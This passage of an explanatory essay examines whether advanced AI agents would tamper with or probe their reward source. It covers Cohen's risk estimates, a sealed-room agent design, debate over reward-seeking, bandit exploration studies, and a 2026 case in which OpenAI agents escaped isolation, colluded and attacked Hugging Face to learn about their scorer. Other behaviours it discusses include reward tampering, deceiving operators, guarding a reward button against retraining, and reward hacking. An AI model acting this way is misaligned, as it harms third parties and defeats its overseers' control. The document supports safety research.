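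A Bayes-optimal agent satisfies the assumption by definition, but it may still rationally decline to test the source of its reward if its prior gives enough weight to the possibility that any tampering would lead to disaster.

Soon after the paper appeared, Cohen estimated how often each assumption would fail for extremely advanced agents that plan for the long term and are run by people who are not trying to avoid the assumptions. He supposed that at least ten groups run such agents.

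| Assumption | Cohen's probability that it fails for at least this share of agents |
|---|---|
| 1. Generating hypotheses | 10% for a share of 5% |
| 2. Rational learning | 40% for a share of 40%; 10% for 80%; 5% for 90% |
| 3. No large bias | 25% for a share of 35%; 10% for 75%; 3% for 90% |
| 4. Cheap test | 30% for a share of 30%; 10% for 70%; 3% for 90% |
| 5. Possible achievements | 15% for a share of 10% |
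| 6. Winning against people | 5% for a share of 1% |

He describes these numbers as biased towards optimism. A failed assumption offers a way to avoid catastrophe, so he set the probabilities of failure higher than he believes, without saying by how much. Even so, he gives at least 60% probability to Assumption 2 holding for more than 60% of these agents. He thinks the assumption could fail by accident, because some models are already trained with penalties that keep them close to imitations of people, and these penalties resemble quantilization. He expects developers to find such penalties much less useful once reinforcement learning generally outperforms people.

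The shares matter because one agent could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If rational learning failed for 40% of these agents, the other 60% would still be dangerous. Cohen gives a 10% probability that every one of them violates at least one assumption. When he adds the other routes to safety he considers, such as effective laws, he gets at most a 61% chance of survival. These numbers are his own judgements and do not come from observing agents.

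### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe an agent designed to have no use for power over the outside world. They first proposed it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. It acts in episodes with a fixed number of steps and tries to maximise only the reward of the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the agent receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step of the episode, and then the door opens.

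The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until every reward of the episode is final. Taking over the world would therefore come too late to raise any reward the agent cares about. Cohen considers this setup a way to avoid Assumption 5, because the physical barrier gives a theoretical reason why the agent cannot gain outside control during an episode. A short horizon alone would only make the experiment less worthwhile. Despite its short horizon, the agent can still learn from all its earlier episodes.

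The distal and proximal hypotheses also apply inside the room. The agent may believe that its reward is the number the operator enters (distal) or the number the computer stores (proximal). The two numbers have always matched, so a model of the world could predict everything the agent has seen and still be wrong about which one is the reward. If the agent believed it was the stored number, it might trick the operator into altering the computer's memory by starting some process after leaving the room.

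The design addresses this through the prior, which reduces a model's weight by a constant factor for every extra cell of memory it uses during an episode but doesn't limit memory use between episodes. An accurate model can stop simulating the outside world while the door is shut and update it afterwards, but a model in which outside events affect the current episode's rewards has to track them as they happen. Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate model of the second kind uses more memory than the true environment. Under this assumption, they prove that as the memory penalty becomes more severe, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

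Their evidence for the assumption is preliminary. They compared the smallest neural networks that succeeded at each of ten standard control tasks, and larger tasks generally needed larger networks. The widest layer had 20 units for a task whose state takes two numbers to describe and 1,600 for one that takes 24, but a task with three numbers needed only 8. The comparison also doesn't test whether adding an outside world to the same task requires more memory. They name that test as the next step.

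Like Mentee, the agent defers to a human mentor more often when it expects to learn more, but it does so for whole episodes at a time. It has the same guarantees as Mentee. When the agent acts alone, it plans with only the most probable model, so it assigns no value to finding out whether another model is true. The design appears to avoid Assumption 2 as well.

The agent still has an incentive to deceive the operator, who rewards answers that seem convincing. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people could adjust the system until it worked. The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside, but the operator could prevent this by doing nothing after leaving. Like AIXI, the agent is far beyond what any computer can run. Cohen expects that few developers would accept the inconvenience of a sealed room without regulation.

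### Whether training produces agents that want reward

The argument so far concerns agents that try to maximise reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner disputes that training generally produces such agents. He addresses policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the world. In these methods, a neural network acts, and the training algorithm then adjusts it so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The network doesn't have to predict reward or even represent it. Training strengthens whatever internal processes led to the rewarded behaviour, and those could include a wish for clean floors as easily as a wish for high scores.

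Turner tests for reward-seeking by asking what an agent would prefer if it could complete the task or receive the reward, but not both. For example, it might prefer to receive reward without eating a pizza, or to eat the pizza without receiving reward. The agent faces the same choice with the sheet of paper. An agent that cares about the box would have no reason to cover the camera, even if it knew exactly how that would affect its reward.

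*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) supports part of this objection, because it warns that training a model on an objective does not guarantee that the model will pursue that objective rather than a proxy. A game character that has always found a star at the right-hand edge of the screen may learn to go right. Cohen calls this a failure to consider enough hypotheses and expects it to limit how capable such agents can become. When the star moves, a good agent tries the more plausible goal and uses the reward to correct itself. It can do this only if it still sees its reward after training.

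Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope also hold that an agent may deliberately avoid experiences that would change its goals. A defender of their view compares such an agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than any meditation. The monk refuses to try them because he knows they would also make him care about narcotics.

An agent with such a goal can lose by running the experiment, because further training may change the goal. Suppose the household robot cares about clean floors, which it values at 0.9 per step. If it sends itself a score from the phone, there is a 1% chance that further training will turn it into a robot that cares about scores. The floors would then be worth only 0.2 per step by its present standards. Over 10,000 steps, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.7 × 10,000 = 70. The robot places no value on higher scores, so it would refuse to run the test even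 if it took no time.

This reasoning requires that the robot already has a goal other than reward, that training continues while it acts, and that it foresees what training would do. A newly initialised network has no such goal and can't foresee the effects of training, so it could come across the phone before it had any goal to protect. AIXI's only goal is to maximise reward, and new evidence changes its beliefs about what produces reward without changing that goal.

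An agent that protects its goals may still want to control the source of its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Pope remarks that an AI would probably want control over its reward button to prevent training from changing its values in ways it didn't endorse. It would guard the button rather than press it, so people could lose control of the button even if the agent never experimented to learn what its reward tracked.

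### Unfamiliar video games

Cohen replies with the example of an agent that is repeatedly given unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to use the first few tries to find out what raises the score and the rest to raise it. In the earlier bandit problem, the noiseless arm was worth trying at any probability above about 2% when 50 tries were left, so a competent player would test many guesses. Pope's side answers that people do this by starting with expectations about what counts as success and adjusting them to the game. Cohen thinks an agent that does this is deliberately maximising reward, because it takes the score as evidence of success and then does whatever brings success.

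In his view, it doesn't matter whether the agent wants reward for its own sake. He takes the claim that an agent "just wants to win at chess" to mean that it is certain reward comes only from winning at chess. Such certainty requires a very strong bias, which would handicap an agent that has to keep learning new tasks.

The example shows convincingly that some agents must learn during use what earns reward, but it mainly concerns ordinary uncertainty about which actions raise the score. An agent could excel at every game without investigating whether success means the score in the game's memory or the digits on the screen, because the two always agree in normal play. The distinction could have practical consequences. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. But if training never rewarded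 such a trick, skill at the games gives little indication of whether the agent would look for one.

Cohen's stronger reply is that any agent that learns its goal as it goes must treat some observation as information about that goal, and every observation reaches it through physical equipment. A chatbot certain that success means hearing its user say "perfect, that's great" could still interfere with what its microphone picks up.

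This reply conflates two ways of using an observation. An agent can value the words themselves, or it can treat them as evidence of whether it has helped. If it treats them as evidence and considers how they came about, it learns nothing about the user by playing itself a recording. In the example of the two objectives, an agent that treated its objective as a fixed fact likewise gained nothing by forcing the owner to say "A". As long as nobody tampers with the microphone, both kinds of chatbot behave identically and receive the same rewards, so training does not favour either. Which one results depends on the biases of the training process, and the video games provide no evidence about those.

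Turner's objection has a comparable weakness. In September 2023 he added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that the objection can fail even for these methods. Training on many different tasks may produce a network that contains its own learning algorithm, which may build a model of the world and plan for reward. One would expect this in training like Cohen's games. The essay therefore gives good reason to doubt that every trained agent will seek reward, but not to conclude that none will.

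Both sides also cite human behaviour. People seldom devote their lives to stimulating their own reward circuits, which Turner and Pope take as evidence that a learning system can be highly capable without pursuing its reward signal. Cohen replies that people have many innate drives that reinforcement learning did not teach them, such as sexual attraction, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what agents trained only on reward would do. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet few pursue that aim directly, which Cohen attributes to how slowly evolution works. He argues that it has not had time to adapt human behaviour to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate such a situation in advance and correct the agent's policy.

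Turner has since distinguished models that pursue reward to achieve some other goal from models that value reward for its own sake. Both kinds can mention reward in their written reasoning, so he calls for more careful tests of a model's primary motivation. Cohen's argument covers both kinds for as long as they pursue reward, but they could behave differently once they had a chance to tamper with it. A model that values reward for its own sake would tamper whenever it expected to get away with it, while the other kind would tamper only if the extra reward still served its goal.

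## What trained models do

The formal agents explore as much as their definitions require, but language models have no such definition, so researchers have to measure how much they explore. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token. Software draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. When the model works as an agent, some of the text it generates specifies actions, and the results of those actions are added to the text.

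### Exploring in training and exploring in a task

Reinforcement learning explores by sampling. In the policy-gradient methods described earlier, the training algorithm typically has a language model answer the same problem several times, and the answers differ because software draws the tokens at random. The algorithm doesn't calculate what it might learn from an unusual answer, so it is more like an agent that explores at random than like a Bayes-optimal one.

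After training, the network usually stays fixed, but the model can still experiment within a task. If it opens a cupboard in an unfamiliar flat and finds a mop, that discovery is added to the text it works from and can influence what it does next. Cohen's second assumption, that an advanced agent rationally weighs the benefits and downsides of learning, is about choices like this. Varied sampling in training doesn't guarantee that a model will experiment within a task. It may never do so if experimenting earned no reward in the tasks it was trained on.

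### Language models in bandit problems

According to *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), studies from 2024 found that most language models explored poorly in bandit problems, although GPT-4 did better with certain prompts. Researchers later ran experiments to find out why.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model played 64 bandit problems of 50 pulls, writing out its reasoning before choosing. With ten arms, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried only 45%. The models tried hardly any new arms after the tenth pull. When they didn't write out their reasoning, they tried only about a quarter of the ten arms.

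The researchers compared the models with a player that chose at random and with UCB (short for upper confidence bound), a standard bandit algorithm. UCB pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + C × √(log t / n)

where t is the total number of pulls so far, n is the number of pulls of that arm, and C is a constant. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It keeps growing for an arm that UCB neglects, so UCB eventually tries every arm again. The models beat the random player easily but generally lost more reward than UCB. With 20 arms the larger models did better than UCB, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the small number of pulls.

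The largest model knew the method but often didn't follow it. When the researchers told it to write out UCB, calculate the values and act on them, it identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. Even after a correct calculation, it chose the best arm it had already tried 58% of the time and the UCB arm 21% of the time. When one arm appeared many times in the smallest model's history, the model chose that arm 96% of the time, even when the arm gave little reward.

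After 30,000 reinforcement learning updates, the share of arms the smallest model tried had risen by about 12 percentage points. Adding a reward of 1 during training for each untried arm it chose raised that share from about 50% to 70%. Making the models try every arm once at the start helped most, and the largest model then nearly matched UCB. That model could evidently use information well but did not collect enough by itself.

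Chen and colleagues found that training can also make a model abandon a good arm. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits with 50 pulls, then tested them on 64 problems of 300 pulls each. The table shows the larger model's results on the kind of noisy rewards it was trained on.

| Player | Average reward per pull | Pulls of the best arm | Pulls of the arm with the highest average so far | Runs without the best arm from step 150 on |
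|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest average so far | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 16 of 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 85% | 0 of 64 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 3 of 64 |
| Qwen before bandit training | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0 of 64 |
| Qwen trained on bandit rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 3 of 64 |
| Qwen rewarded for matching UCB's choices | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 6 of 64 |

Before training, the model never went the whole second half of a run without pulling the best arm, but only because it spread its pulls across the arms, and it earned the least reward. Training raised its reward to the level of the standard algorithms. The 3-billion-parameter model learned little from bandit rewards alone, though it did learn with UCB as its teacher.

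A difference of three runs between the last version and UCB is weak evidence that training made the model give up too early. The model's written reasoning is more informative. In 98% of cases, the model mentioned a rule like UCB's, but with log(n + 1) in place of log t. The bonus for a neglected arm then stops growing. Suppose that C = 0.5, one arm keeps averaging 0.8, and another has averaged 0.2 over three unlucky pulls. UCB returns to the unlucky arm after about 240 pulls. The model's rule keeps that arm's value at 0.54, so it never selects the arm again. The model followed its rule only loosely and often made arithmetic mistakes, but most of its departures from the rule favoured the arm with the highest average.

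Giving up on a good arm can be rational, since a Bayes-optimal agent sometimes does it too. The training problems lasted 50 pulls, and a rule that suits 50 pulls will often stop exploring too early for 300. This may also explain why reinforcement learning made Gemma try more arms but made Qwen greedier. In both cases, training favoured the amount of exploration that worked well in the training problems. Before training, the smallest Gemma model explored too little, while Qwen spread its pulls too widely.

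### Unfamiliar tasks

Stronger models have also explored too little in tasks other than bandits. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested then state-of-the-art models on three kinds of interactive task with a limited number of steps. The models often did significantly worse than simple rules for balancing exploration and exploitation. They also gained little from having more steps, although exploring is normally more worthwhile when more steps remain. Dividing the same number of steps among several separate runs improved their results, even though theory predicts no gain from this in these tasks. This may be because a run that settles early on a poor option doesn't affect the others. Periodically summarising the history also helped.

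Developers may be causing some of this. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) points out that developers usually optimise agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible, so the agents miss details of their environment that they don't immediately need. Telling an agent to explore is not always enough. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to explore three text-based environments without a task, then compared their later performance with that of agents that started the task immediately. Exploring badly could make performance worse.

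Agents often found a shortcut to a high score but did not take it in experiments reported in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted complete solutions in the environments where agents were working. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of those runs. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, they read in over 90% of attempts that a certain command would return the full solution, but used it in fewer than 7% of attempts. Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack curiosity about unexpected information, though some agents may instead have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating.

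### How training narrows a model's answers

Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of answers a model tries. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by one method 95% of the time and by another 5% of the time. If it samples eight answers, there is a 66% chance that none of them uses the second method. In that case, training can reinforce only the first method, which makes the second rarer still, even if it would work on problems where the first fails.

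Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose training raises p from 50% to 90% on one problem and lowers it from 5% to 0% on another. Averaged across the two problems, pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 45%, while pass@64 falls from 98% to 50%. Someone who can check 64 answers would therefore do better with the model from before training, even though the trained model is better when only one answer is wanted.

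*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a milder version of this for Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper concludes that training lets the model solve essentially no problems that it could not solve before, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one model and a difference of about three points. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Yue and colleagues in which the original model also overtook the trained one once both had enough attempts.

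Training can make even a model's correct answers more alike. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared a Qwen 2.5 model before and after training with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer against the average of its group. Researchers sampled eight answers per problem and used three measures of how varied the correct ones were. All three fell on all six sets of mathematics problems. One fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on grade-school problems, but only from 0.48 to 0.44 on olympiad problems.

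Another common measure is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with lower entropy tend to give less varied answers, but that performance can keep improving without entropy falling. Low entropy is not necessarily harmful. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that entropy falls both when a model stops making mistakes and when it forgets a valid method, and that measuring entropy alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

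Designers can penalise this narrowing directly. The KL penalty described earlier averages over the trained model's answers, so the penalty for dropping an answer is small. If the original model used each of two methods half the time and the trained model uses only one, the penalty is 1 bit. If the penalty averages over the original model's answers instead, it is infinite, because the trained model gives no probability to half of them. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes penalties of this second type, which train the model to keep giving answers it could already give.

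Narrowing seems to be worse in unfamiliar environments. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) trained agents on text versions of the puzzle games Sokoban, FrozenLake and Sudoku. Training made a single attempt more likely to succeed but lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Both measures improved in ALFWorld and WebShop, which were easier for the model to process. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent training with GRPO on simulated science experiments kept repeating actions that had failed, and its score stopped improving. Researchers have also studied models that deliberately explore too little during training.

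### Reasoning about the grader

In these experiments, models had to find out which actions or answers scored well. Some models also reason about who or what is doing the scoring, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call metagaming in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. A comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* quotes their finding that metagaming became more frequent during a stage of training meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 model. This stage came before any safety training, so safety training can't have caused the increase.

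Metagaming does not have to lead to cheating. A programmer who considers what hidden tests might check will often write better code. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya's view that metagaming is broadly useful and not misaligned in itself. In the same stage of training, the models rarely succeeded at reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

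A model can also guess wrongly about its grader. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises a safety test but concludes that it will score well by following every instruction, when the test checks whether it refuses dangerous ones. The model forms this hypothesis about its reward by reasoning, without acting to test it. Such reasoning shows that a model can consider what earns reward, but not that it would give up any reward to find out.

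It is hard to tell from this reasoning whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, almost any mention of reward sets off long chains of reasoning about what the designers would want the model to think they want, and these chains can be interpreted in nearly any way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) look for a test that depends less on what the model writes. The idea is that changing a model's beliefs about what earns reward should affect its behaviour more if it seeks reward than if it doesn't.

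### The Hugging Face incident

The most extensive record of agents investigating their grader is in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR judged that the agents seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the scorer worked, and less by stealing answers.

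The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into using the method the instructions require. The agents soon found another way to produce the correct answers, but a paper about the benchmark had led them to believe that the scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained that way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so an agent could have passed by submitting its answer. But submitting ended the agent's run, so it would have learned whether the check existed too late to use that knowledge.

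METR inferred the motives from what the agents wrote while reasoning. It used AI systems to classify the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The classifiers tagged 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. An agent could be tagged with several motives. When the classifiers had to choose a main one, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

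These figures are uncertain. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail and says that the two most common motives were often hard to tell apart. The classifiers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, and METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. An agent's writing may also not fully explain why it acts.

Some agents explicitly weighed the benefit of learning more against the risk. One planned to run an experiment on the scorer after submitting its answer. It then estimated that the method it wanted to test would help in fewer than 5% of cases, while the risk of spoiling its own result might be above 20%, so it cancelled the experiment. A Bayes-optimal agent makes the same kind of comparison, but this agent's numbers were rough and nobody checked them.

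Other agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, to provide information to the rest. An agent that cared only about its own score would normally refuse to do this, but some of these agents believed the scorer would reject their answers anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. Several also wrote that they wanted to help their peers. The incident therefore differs from the case of a single agent that investigates its reward to increase its own future reward.

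METR's findings can't establish how often agents behave this way in general. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR mostly read the records of agents that had used the message board, a small share of all the agents OpenAI had started. These agents also influenced one another, so the 700 participants are not 700 independent observations. The investigation did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or how training had produced the behaviour.

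The impossible tasks probably mattered a great deal. An agent that can't succeed by ordinary means loses almost nothing by investigating its scorer and could gain a passing score, while an agent already doing well has more to lose and less to gain. This could partly explain why METR's agents spent days studying the scorer while those in Engländer and colleagues' experiments often ignored a solution in front of them, though the two groups also differed in their models and instructions.

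### Evidence about rational learning

The bandit experiments show that a model can know how to explore and still fail to do it, so a model that can explain the value of information won't necessarily act on it. They are weaker evidence about Cohen's assumption, which concerns extremely advanced agents, because the Gemma and Qwen models were small even at the time of testing.

A high score would not confirm the assumption either. The Qwen model that learned to match UCB earned slightly more than UCB while using a rule that can abandon a good arm permanently. Stopping exploration early would not refute the assumption, since that can be Bayes-optimal. A better test would vary the number of steps left, how much reward the model gives up to experiment, and the chance that an experiment leads to something better, then check whether the model explores more when it should. JafariRaviz and colleagues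 found weak gains from extra steps, which suggests that the models in their study would have done poorly on such a test.

None of these experiments tested whether a model would give up reward to find out what its reward tracks. The agents in the Hugging Face incident seem to have assumed that the scorer's verdict was what counted, and they investigated how to get a favourable one. Their behaviour makes it more plausible that capable agents will study a grader when ordinary methods fail. It gives much less reason to expect that an agent already earning high reward would risk it to learn whether that reward depends on the work or on the signal.
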